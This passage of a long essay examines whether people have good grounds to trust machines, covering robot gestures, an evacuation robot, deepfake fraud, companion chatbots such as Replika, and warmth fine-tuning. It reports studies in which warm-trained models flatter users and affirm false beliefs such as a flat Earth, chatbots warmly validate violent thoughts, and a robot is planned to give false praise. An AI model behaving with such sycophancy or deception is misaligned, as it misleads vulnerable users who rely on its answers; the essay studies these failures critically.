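So the most knowledgeable model on this test was far from the most willing to admit ignorance. When Claude Fable 5.1 gave a full answer to one of these questions, it was right about 76% of the time (68 out of 90). A user who had learned from Gemini 4 Argon to take a direct answer as a sign of knowledge would be wrong to apply that rule to the other model. It also takes time to learn which people are usually right when they sound confident.

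Companies may have little reason to make their models sound less sure. The people in the puzzle experiment rated highly confident advice more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 compared with 1.87 on a four-point scale). The accuracy of that confidence made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 compared with 2.09). Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, so Michael and colleagues warn that models could become more overconfident if people prefer an assured tone.

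A model can state any level of confidence, accurate or not, so the statement alone is not a reliable signal in the way that a blush, which is hard to fake, might be. But stated confidence is easy to check, unlike the pauses in a friend's voice, which hardly anyone could test systematically. Anyone can ask a model a few hundred questions with known answers, record how sure it says it is, and compare that with how often it is right.

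## Machines given a body, a face or a voice

Engineers can give a machine many of the cues that text lacks. A robot can nod and smile, a voice assistant can sound friendly, and software can produce a video of someone who isn't there. If people had trouble trusting machines only because these cues were missing, adding them would solve the problem.

### Bodies that can be hurt

Some philosophers think trust depends on more than emotional cues. The Danish philosopher and theologian K. E. Løgstrup argued in 1956 that trust is rooted in having a body. People can be hurt and need one another to survive, so they have to entrust themselves to others without knowing how those others will respond. He also thought that people prejudge those they have never met, and that these prejudices usually break down when they meet in person.

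Ess (2020), in *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies*, builds on Løgstrup to argue that people can rely on machines but not trust them. A trusted person chooses whether to honour the trust. Ess doubts that a machine can make this choice, because judging which principles apply to a particular case takes practical wisdom, which programs probably can't reproduce. Machines also have no real emotions, so Ess considers it deceptive for a robot to imitate them to win a user's trust. Ess also points out that the software agents people meet online have no bodies.

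A robot has a body, but not in the sense that matters to Løgstrup. Two people who meet can hurt each other, which gives both a reason to behave well, and each knows what it is like to be hurt, which makes sympathy possible. A robot's body provides neither, because when a person and a robot meet, only the person has anything to lose. Someone can break a robot's arm, but there is no good evidence that this is bad for the robot, and its owner can buy another arm.

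This argument is about vulnerability rather than visible cues. A postcard seller on eBay, whom the buyer never sees, is still as vulnerable as anyone else. A robot can display every gesture of a vulnerable creature without being one, so if Løgstrup is right, better gestures will not make up for its lack of vulnerability.

But trust between people can be reasonable when the vulnerability is very one-sided. A patient under anaesthetic can't hurt the surgeon, and trusts them because of their training and past results. Løgstrup's argument explains why people need trust better than it explains when they have good grounds for it. His claim about meeting in person is also too strong, since members of groups that communicated only by computer eventually trusted each other as much as members of groups that met.

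People readily take a robot's physical features as signs of a mind. Piacente (2026), in *Los ojos aumentan la conexión con los robots humanoides*, describes experiments led by Jari Hietanen at Tampere University in Finland. The researchers showed people pairs of pictures of humanoid robots that were identical except that one had eyes. People thought the robots with eyes were more capable of thinking, controlling themselves and having experiences, whether the robot looked like a child or an adult and whether its eyes were on a screen or built into its head. Hietanen argues that seeing a mind in a robot makes people more willing to cooperate with it. Yet painted eyes that can't see would presumably have a similar effect.

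### Pepper interrupts

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) tested how a robot's expressive gestures affect trust when it starts making mistakes. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. A hidden operator controlled it, following a script. For half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. For the other half, it followed the same script but stayed still.

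In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each participant talked with the robot Pepper three times, beginning with four minutes of small talk about a subject such as travel or music. They then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one they had not chosen. After that they ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change the ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two conversations, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked participants to repeat themselves and defended its choices with bad arguments.

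The researchers counted how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's advice, and asked them how much they trusted it. A forehead sensor tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain. Saliva samples taken three times showed the level of oxytocin, a hormone people usually associate with affection.

Once the robot Pepper began making errors, its influence on decisions fell by more than half. Reported trust in it fell sharply whether or not it nodded and made eye contact.

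Accounts of the study differ on whether expressiveness worsened the loss of trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further for the expressive robot. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that errors reduced trust and influence for both robots, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded. The clearest differences between the two robots therefore seem to be in the brain and hormone measurements.

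When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two regions of the prefrontal cortex, and the regions became more closely coordinated. Ayaz and colleagues associate one region with noticing broken expectations and the other with working out what someone else intends. Stronger coordination predicted higher oxytocin, higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, and lower trust predicted less influence on decisions. They did not find this chain for the motionless robot. They suggest that participants saw the motionless robot's errors as technical faults but the expressive robot's as bad behaviour, and that oxytocin here was a sign of wariness.

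This interpretation goes somewhat beyond the data. The chain comes from exploratory analyses of about 25 men per robot, and these brain regions are involved in many functions, so activity in them can't show that anyone felt betrayed. The faulty conversation came last, when participants may have been tired, and analyses that accounted for the order gave the pattern only slight support. Pepper's errors were mostly bad manners, so the results may not apply to a robot that makes a practical mistake, such as dropping a plate.

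Other brain research suggests that people respond somewhat differently to robots than to one another. In *Precuneus brain response changes differently during human–robot and human–human dyadic social interaction*, Spatola and Chaminade (2022) scanned people's brains during twelve one-minute conversations, alternating between a person and a robotic head. Activity in a region involved in social thinking increased over successive conversations with the person, but not with the robot. *Perceived facial happiness during conversation correlates with insular and hypothalamus activity* similarly reports that activity in two regions linked to bonding rose with the happiness on a human partner's face, but not with the happiness on a robot's.

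The men in the Pepper experiment had good reason to take less advice from a partner that argued badly. If they also thought Pepper was being rude, they were mistaken, because it was following a script. That mistake could lead them to expect Pepper to apologise and behave better the next day, as a rude person might, when a faulty robot will go on interrupting until someone repairs it.

### Warmth in a fortune-telling game

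Trust can grow quickly when a robot makes no such errors. In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) had 40 people, mostly students and recent graduates, talk about personal concerns with a social robot called Navel. In each of three rounds, participants described a concern and drew a card from an on-screen fortune-telling deck. Navel then interpreted the card's symbols and asked how they might relate to the participant's life. Each round lasted four or five minutes, and all three took place in one 45-minute visit, so the study was more like one long conversation than a developing friendship.

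For half of the participants, Navel had a lively face, spoke warmly, used their names and referred back to earlier topics. For the others, it had a neutral face and a detached manner. The warm version praised people's "deep and courageous reflections", while the neutral one told them their reflections were "noted".

In a study by Ning and colleagues, affective trust, which is based on care and closeness, averaged 5.07 with a warm robot and 4.36 with a neutral one. Cognitive trust, which is based on competence and reliability, averaged 4.63 with the warm robot and 4.30 with the neutral one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .087). Across both versions, affective trust rose from 4.51 after the first round to 4.86 after the third, while cognitive trust did not change reliably. The researchers conclude that people quickly decide how competent a robot is but take longer to feel close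 to it, much as they do with other people.

This is plausible, and 13 participants said their view of Navel's ability had stayed about the same. But the researchers did not measure trust until after the first round, so they could not observe cognitive trust forming. They also analysed the two kinds of trust separately, and a reliable rise in one but not the other does not establish that they grew at different rates. Everyone drew the same cards in the same order, so people may simply have preferred the third card.

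Participants had little reason to place extra trust in the warm robot. It really could remember earlier topics, which could be useful. However, the researchers had designed both versions to be equally competent, and there is no reason to think that Navel cared more about the participants in one version than in the other. The cards held no special insight, as the researchers explained to participants afterwards. People tend to find vague statements personally meaningful, which is why horoscopes can seem accurate.

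Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, similarly found that people trusted one version of a robot more without getting reliably better results. Participants solved puzzles with Misty-II, a robot that worked without a hidden operator. In one puzzle, they asked it yes-or-no questions to identify a suspect among 24 faces. The version they trusted more offered encouragement and help when its software inferred that someone was frustrated, while the other gave little more than direct answers. The difference in trust shrank when the robot had trouble communicating. This was a small pilot study, and participants were not assigned to the two versions fully at random.

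### Following a robot through smoke

People may also trust a robot that shows no warmth, even after seeing it fail. Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire to test this in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, volunteers followed a brightly coloured machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. For some volunteers, the robot first went to the wrong room and circled twice.

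The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red, with white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The door they had come in by was in another direction and had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it get lost. Smaller tests of other failures brought the total to 42 volunteers. Of these, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit, according to Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). So 11 of the 16 people in the smaller tests followed it. Some of those 16 had seen it stop moving and heard an experimenter say it was broken. Others saw it point towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of them still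 did not leave the way they had come in.

Following the robot was defensible in some versions of the experiment. The way back led through smoke, and people could reasonably suppose that a building's emergency robot had information about the fire. Its getting lost on the way to a conference room was only weak evidence that it didn't. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. But these reasons hardly justify following a robot that someone has just declared broken, or one that is pointing at a pile of furniture.

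People lose trust in a robot more quickly when they are under less pressure. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) reports a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. According to Georgia Tech, the researchers think the robot may have become an authority figure during a staged fire, when people had little time to think. In a later experiment, described in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning. A robot then offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it.

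Pepper lost more than half its influence after its errors, while the emergency robot seems to have lost none. The experiments differ too much to show that Pepper's gestures made people more careful. But the emergency robot had no face or friendly manner, so a label and the appearance of purpose can apparently be enough to make people trust a machine too much.

### Friendly voices and eerie faces

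A pleasant voice may also lower people's guard. Andrew Chen and colleagues analysed a survey of 277 voice assistant users, according to the University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (October 2026). Users who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more thought it less of a security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. The researchers found that a humanlike voice affected perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, and that the effect became stronger as people felt more comfortable.

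Chen suggests that people rely on their feelings because they can't easily judge the technology behind the voice. The survey can't rule out the reverse, that people enjoy an assistant more when they already think it is safe. Either way, the actual risk depends on what the device records, where the company stores the recordings and who can access them, and a friendlier voice changes none of these.

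Human features can also put people off. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they are almost human and suddenly seem eerie. He proposed that liking recovers once a robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person, and he called the dip the uncanny valley.

Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies of how the uncanny valley affects trust in robots and other artificial agents. Many found that eeriness reduced trust, but others found no effect. Some failed to produce an eerie feeling, so they could not test its effect on trust. Most used still pictures or imaginary situations, and most asked people about their trust instead of observing what they did.

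The uncanny valley is also hard to demonstrate. Comparing two robots can show only whether people prefer one to the other, because detecting a dip requires at least three points. Alipour and colleagues cite recommendations to test three to five levels of human likeness and to collect separate ratings of how human each figure looks and how eerie it feels. Without those ratings, a researcher might mistake a robot that looks ill or dead for one that looks almost human.

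How much people say they trust humanlike machines can differ from how much they rely on them. In a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp, which the review describes, people reported more trust in an adviser that looked more human. But its appearance did not affect how much they relied on its advice. Their reliance depended mainly on how good the advice was.

Eeriness is poor evidence that a robot will give bad advice, but it could help people detect a fake human, since a voice that doesn't match the lips may give away a synthetic video. It will become less useful for this as the software improves, because on Mori's theory the eerie feeling disappears when the imitation is good enough.

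### Nervous by design

Another way to protect people is to make machines show when something is wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the evacuation researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, in *RoboLeaks* (2025), propose a robot that looks nervous when it lies.

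Esposito and colleagues plan an experiment with Furhat, a robot with an animated face projected onto its head. Furhat would help a student play Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In two versions of the experiment, it would sometimes praise bad guesses to keep the student motivated. In the first, it would give this false praise calmly. In the second, it would appear nervous while doing so. It would widen its eyes, blink 50% more often, stumble over words, pause for up to half a second and raise the pitch of some words by 10 to 15 hertz. In a third version, it would give only accurate feedback. The researchers predict that students will trust the nervous robot more than the one that gives false praise calmly, but less than the one that gives only accurate feedback.

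If a robot were programmed to blink nervously when it gave false praise, the blinking would not be leakage in Ekman and Friesen's sense, because the robot has no fear to hide. It would be a warning signal designed to look like nervousness. A programmer would write separate instructions for the praise and the blinking, and could delete either without affecting the other.

A programmed signal can be excellent evidence of lying. If the robot blinked rapidly whenever its program produced false praise, and at no other time, a student who knew the rule could detect every such lie. No human sign of lying is nearly as reliable. However, the program can only flag statements that it represents as false, so the robot would not blink rapidly when it made an honest mistake.

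The proposal also has conflicting aims, because Esposito and colleagues want the signs to make the deception more transparent without spoiling its effect. The signs of nervousness can inform only a student who notices them, and that student will probably stop believing the praise. The researchers suggest that the signs could work subconsciously, but people do barely better than chance at detecting lies from such signs in each other, and a red light would be easier to understand.

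Even a perfect sign protects people only from robots that have it. Imagine 1,000 statements by robots from many different makers, of which 100 are false. If every maker installs the sign, a statement without it is never false. But makers who want to deceive customers have a reason to leave it out. Suppose that they are responsible for 80 of the 100 false statements, and that the other 20 come with the sign:

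P(false | no sign) = 80 / (900 + 80) ≈ 8%

A customer who sees no sign should therefore lower the estimated chance of a false statement only from 10% to about 8%. Customers who take a calm face as a mark of honesty would be worse protected than those who had never heard of the sign. A law requiring the sign, enforced by inspections, would make a calm face much more informative.

The robot's nervousness would itself be a pretence, and Ess objects to artificial emotion for that reason. Members of the public may mind this less than other kinds of deception. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people each read about one of three kinds of deceptive robot. They thought a robot was most deceptive, and approved of it least, when it concealed an ability or state. They minded less when it pretended to have one. But telling people that an emotion is artificial may not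 stop them from responding to it, because, as Esposito and colleagues note, people can react to a robot as if it were alive while knowing that it isn't.

### Familiar faces on a video call

Software can also produce deepfakes, synthetic video and audio that imitate real people. In early 2024, criminals used them to steal about HK$200 million (US$25 million) from the engineering firm Arup. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud at first, but then joined a video call with people who looked like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. All of them were deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

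Løgstrup thought that people lose their prejudices when they meet face to face. The employee lost a correct suspicion in much the same way.

People trust their colleagues because of their shared history and positions in the company, and they use faces and voices to check who they are talking to. The employee therefore did not need to judge whether a stranger looked honest. The fraud worked because it let an impostor benefit from the real officer's good record, as a thief would by taking over a reliable eBay seller's account. A careful employee can guard against it by ringing the officer on a number the company already has.

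Some researchers hoped to detect deepfakes by checking for a pulse. Each heartbeat changes the colour of a person's skin too slightly for people to notice, but software can detect the change in video. Early deepfakes seemed to lack this pulse, so its absence looked like a good sign of a fake.

In 2025 researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Humboldt University in Berlin, including Clemens Seibold and Peter Eisert, found that high-quality deepfakes can have a pulse. When they put one person's face onto a video of someone else, the pulse in the finished video matched the heartbeat of the person in the original video. The software had carried over tiny changes in skin colour along with the movements, although nobody had designed it to copy a heartbeat. The researchers suggest that detectors could instead examine how blood flow varies across the face, which these fakes did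 not reproduce as well, though this may work only until forgers learn to copy that too.

A pulse is among the hardest bodily signs to fake in person, but on a screen it shows only that someone's heart was beating when a camera recorded them. Even a real pulse on a live call would not show that the caller was honest.

A cue that a robot's maker controls deserves about as much trust as a written promise from that maker. A robot smiles because someone programmed it to, so a user who knows nothing else about the company learns very little from the smile about how the robot will behave. A cue is more useful when someone other than the maker can check it. If an inspector has disconnected a robot's motor a hundred times and seen the warning light come on every time, the light is good evidence, whether or not the robot has a face.

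## A companion chatbot that says it cares

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot that expresses a lot of sympathy. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Joseph Masotti argues that this sympathy leads users to trust machines without good reason.

Masotti imagines a man called Alan, who is struggling with his mental health and describes his troubles to FriendGPT, a chatbot with an animated face. FriendGPT replies that it is sorry, that it hurts to hear how hard things have been, and that it will be there when Alan needs it. The face gives a reassuring smile. Alan comes to trust FriendGPT to go on supporting him. Masotti's argument that he is making a mistake has five steps:

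1. Among people, displays of compassion and guilt usually reflect real concern or remorse, so they are fair evidence of trustworthiness.
2. Chatbots can reproduce these displays.
3. Users judge chatbots by the rule they apply to people, often without meaning to.
4. Most current AI systems are not trustworthy, on any of the main accounts of what trust requires.
5. Therefore the trust that these displays produce is misplaced.

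If the fourth step is right, Alan's trust would be misplaced even without FriendGPT's expressions of sympathy, which only explain how he came to trust it. But Masotti accepts that FriendGPT might still be reliable, and someone who wants support may care more about reliability than about motives. Masotti also thinks, however, that FriendGPT's sympathy is no evidence that it will keep supporting Alan.

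### Sincere sympathy among people

Masotti supports the first step with the example of a driver whose car has broken down on a deserted road. One stranger offers help with a warm smile and a concerned voice, another with a blank face and in a monotone. Most drivers would probably prefer the first stranger, but that shows only how people choose. The second stranger's blank face and monotone might be due to Parkinson's disease, and the experiments with strangers found at best a modest link between such cues and cooperation.

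Masotti also argues that people who fake compassion must be rare, because otherwise nobody would trust anyone because of the emotions they seem to show. This doesn't follow, because people also respond to uninformative cues, as they did to the robot Nexi's gestures.

Still, most sympathy between people who know each other is probably sincere. Even then, the sympathy may add little to what the listener already knew. Suppose that Alan has 100 friends and relatives, of whom 90 would support him through a bad year. When he tells them his troubles, 81 of those 90 say something kind, and so do 6 of the other 10:

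P(supportive | kind words) = 81 / (81 + 6) ≈ 93%

Nearly everyone who says kind words means them, but hearing them raises the probability that the speaker would support Alan only from 90% to 93%. Silence would be more informative, because only 9 of the 13 people who say nothing kind (about 69%) would support him. Alan can trust a friend who says "I'm here for you" mainly because most of his friends are decent people. If he trusts FriendGPT as much when it says the same thing, he is wrongly assuming that 90% of chatbots are dependable too.

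Kind words are also better evidence of what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence than of honesty or knowledge. A friend who hates to see Alan upset probably wants to help him, but may hide an unwelcome truth from him.

### What a chatbot's sympathy can show

Masotti's claim that FriendGPT's sympathy is no evidence at all is slightly too strong. A chatbot that answered Alan's troubles with a list of restaurants would be useless to him, so a fitting reply shows at least some ability to respond to what he wrote. But it doesn't show whether FriendGPT will behave the same way next month.

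A sympathetic tone is even less informative if a chatbot uses it whatever the user says, because the tone then reflects no judgement about whether the user is grieving or planning to hurt someone. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) gave six chatbots ten prompts each. Claude told a lonely user "I'm here for you", while Character.AI and Replika sometimes gave warm, supportive answers to someone describing violent thoughts. The study covered only 60 conversations from early 2025, so it can't show how common this was.

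Masotti makes the same argument about guilt. A digital companion called Sandra offends a user called Jason, then apologises with a pained face and promises not to do it again. Whether Sandra repeats the offence depends on whether the software stores Jason's complaint and uses it. Jason could test this over several weeks, but he can't judge it from the pained face.

### Replika changes the subject

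FriendGPT's promise to be there for Alan is also weak because a company could alter or close the service at any time. This happened to users of Replika, a real companion app whose maker, Luka, advertised it as "The AI companion who cares: Always here to listen and talk." *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions, and that subscribers could engage in erotic roleplay.

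On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. The company removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide and did not explain the change clearly. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote of rejection and heartbreak, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

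Posts mentioning mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the forum's posts after the update, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). A later study by De Freitas's team compared 54,861 posts from before and after Replika's update and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. According to Boles's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else.

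These figures measure what people posted, not their clinical condition. People who post on such forums are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, and an unpopular update attracts complaints. But the rise came straight after each update, and people themselves blamed it, so the updates very probably caused much of the distress.

A company can also withdraw a chatbot more than once. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, then scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026, as The Decoder reports in *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, but Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes users who found the new models different and mourned the old one.

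Lange argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that a relationship with an AI companion has three parties, because the company controls what the companion is. Human carers also depend on employers, who can move a nurse to another ward. But the nurse is still the same person, and may still care about the patient and even visit. Replika's companions, by contrast, could do for their users only what Luka's software allowed.

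Replika users had received affectionate replies for months, so they had some reason to expect them the next day, but much less reason to expect them to continue for years. The companion's expressions of love gave users no information about what an Italian regulator would order or how Luka would respond.

### Training models to sound warmer

Luka changed how its chatbot behaved. A separate concern is that training a chatbot to sound warm could make its answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using GPT-4o, two versions of Meta's Llama, and one model each from Mistral and Qwen.

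The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and facts unchanged, and checked a sample of 50 rewrites. They then trained each of the five models to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

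The original and warm models answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes in all four subjects:

| Subject | Increase in wrong answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates had ranged from 4% to 35%, and they rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the models and questions that warmth affected most. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, cites the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm one started to explain how coughing might help.

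Warmth increased errors more when users expressed sadness. When the researchers added a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points. With that gap, if the original model gave 20 wrong answers out of 100, the warm model would give about 32. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model.

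Warm models were also more likely to agree with users who were wrong. The gap was 11 points when the question included a false belief, and 12.1 when it also included an emotion. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects them, while the warm one responds with sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on knowledge, so the training had not simply damaged them. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

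The most useful control trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' extra errors therefore came from something about the warm replies, not from fine-tuning itself. (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the version that Ibrahim and colleagues first posted, reports this control for only two models.) Instructing models to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

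The experiment doesn't fully separate kindness from agreement. The researchers defined warmth to include validating language, sympathy and an informal style, so the models may have learned to validate what users said, including their mistakes. A chatbot that expressed sympathy without validating anything might be as accurate as a cold one. The five models also date from 2024, and companies may now train for warmth in ways that do less harm.

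Even so, the results are a problem for Alan, who is sad and may hold false beliefs about himself that a friend ought to question. The researchers tested mainly factual questions, but they found early signs that warm models also agree too readily with people who ask for personal advice. For a user like Alan, extra warmth in the same model is a slight reason to trust it less, because it goes with more mistakes. Warmth is less useful for comparing different products, since a warm chatbot built on a strong model may still be more accurate than a cold one built on a weak model.

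GPT-5 was reportedly colder than GPT-4o, but also less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with their mistakes. Some of the people who grieved for GPT-4o's warmth may have been getting less accurate advice from it than GPT-5 would have given them, though their grief was still real.

### Sympathy from a service desk

The third step of Masotti's argument, that users apply the human rule to chatbots, is not always true. *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (University of South Florida, 2026) describes three experiments by Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang on customers who had received bad service. In some versions the chatbot acknowledged and mirrored their frustration. Customers often reacted against this, apparently because they found it intrusive for a machine to recognise and respond to their feelings. They thought the sympathetic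 chatbot was less competent and were less satisfied with the service. *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (University of South Florida, 2026) adds that sympathy from a human employee still helped.

Yin concludes that sympathy from a chatbot can undermine trust, although the reported results concern competence, service quality and satisfaction rather than trust. Customers were right not to treat a sympathetic phrase as a sign that the chatbot would solve their problem. But they also had no good reason to think it less competent, unless its maker had trained it to be warm in a way that made it less accurate.

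*Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* reports suggestive evidence that sympathy makes a chatbot seem warmer to an angry customer when something else has gone wrong, but less competent when the chatbot itself has failed. That fits an experiment with more than 1,200 participants described in UCLA Anderson Review. People who told a chatbot about an incident that had made them angry felt less angry afterwards if it responded with sympathy. A sympathetic chatbot did about as well as a human expert who kept to the facts, though a sympathetic human did best.

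Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) reports earlier experiments on cheerful service chatbots, in which the effect of positive emotion depended on the kind of relationship customers wanted with the service agent. Someone seeking a refund may want only the money, while Replika's users went looking for company. Masotti's argument therefore applies best to companion apps, whose users are the most likely to welcome affection and have the most to lose if they mistake it for a commitment.

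### Reminding users that nobody is there

Masotti considers one remedy, a regular notification he calls an Authenticity Alert. It would tell users that their companion has no feelings and that its expressions are no reason to trust it. He doubts this would work well, because people respond socially to machines even when they know better. In one line of research, people gave a computer overly polite feedback about its performance while denying that computers have feelings.

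In an even less encouraging demonstration in 2001, Sherry Turkle's team showed 30 children how a robot called Cog worked. Its main developer spent half an hour explaining the program that let it follow their movements, but within minutes the children were treating Cog as a playmate again. Adults may be easier to persuade, since the students in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI, though they still warmed to it. Reminders would probably weaken attachment without preventing it.

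The proposed reminder also focuses on the wrong fact. People know that a lift has no feelings and still rely on it, with good reason. Whether language models have internal states that resemble emotions is a separate question, and a user could get the answer wrong without being harmed. It would help Alan more to know that the company can change FriendGPT without his agreement and, if tests show it, that FriendGPT makes more mistakes when he is sad.

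Bhat and Long recommend changing the interface to help users understand what AI is. For example, they object to text that appears gradually, as if someone were typing, because it suggests that the chatbot is thinking. This is a weak example, since language models do produce their answers a piece at a time. A better example is a phrase such as "I'm here for you", which promises something the software can't guarantee.

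### Making the promise true

Another remedy is to make a chatbot's behaviour match its displays. If FriendGPT tells Alan it will support him, its maker would design it to do so and guarantee that it does. Masotti thinks Alan could then reasonably rely on FriendGPT, even if it still had no motives that deserved trust. Its display would be informative, like the nervous robot's blinking.

Masotti sees two obstacles. The first is that the same display can mean different things in different cultures, so an enthusiastic manner that Americans take as a sign of commitment may not reassure Japanese users. A company could deal with this by stating the commitment in plain words. The second, more serious obstacle is that the company could still shut FriendGPT down or change it.

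A guarantee about the future has to bind the company, since the chatbot can't hold its owner to a promise. A contract could require several months' notice of major changes, or let users keep an old version for a fixed period. Luka did something similar when it let earlier users go back to the old version, and De Freitas and colleagues expected this to reduce the sense of loss. But no contract helps much if the company goes bankrupt, and a regulator may have good reason to demand an immediate change, for example if children can see sexual content.

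### Doing without the warmth

Masotti concludes that developers should either make their systems trustworthy or stop them from eliciting trust. The simplest way to stop a system from eliciting trust is to remove its emotional displays. Users would then have fewer misleading cues. The results for the cold models in the fine-tuning experiment suggest that this need not make a chatbot less accurate.

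It could also take away something that helps people. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, and an experiment that found AI companions reduce loneliness. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient by giving them a sense of security.

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for treatment. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had designed. The 210 participants had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, while the rest went on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, considerably more than among those who waited. Users also rated their bond with Therabot about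 as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

The trial doesn't show that the warmth was responsible. Therabot also offered exercises and advice, while people on the waiting list had no exercises, no advice and no one to talk to. A fairer test of warmth would compare two versions of the same chatbot that differ only in tone. The trial does give patients a reason to rely on Therabot for a few weeks of treatment, because it measured what happened to people who used it. The researchers also monitored the conversations for safety, which the maker of an ordinary companion app may not do.

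A warm chatbot may also make people less interested in human contact. In an experiment reported by Inc. Russia, 167 students read conversations with either a sympathetic chatbot or a dry, mechanical one. Those who read the sympathetic version rated their own psychological well-being higher but were less interested in keeping up contact with people. A second experiment with 350 students found that both effects were stronger when the chatbot appeared as a figure in the room through augmented reality. Students' reactions to prepared conversations can't show what happens to someone who talks to a companion every evening for a year, but if chatbots do reduce interest in human contact, that would harm a lonely user more.

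Developers may not have to choose between kindness and accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists, and rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Nobody yet knows how well this would work, but a developer could easily test it by asking a model several hundred questions, each with a sad remark and a false belief, and counting how often it both comforts the user and corrects the mistake. Someone in Alan's position could judge FriendGPT much better by that result than by its smile.

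## Looking inside a language model for states its words do not show

FriendGPT's expressions of sympathy come from its design, so they are not leakage. A language model has no face that could reveal a hidden state, but its makers can record all of its internal activity, which nobody can do with a human brain.

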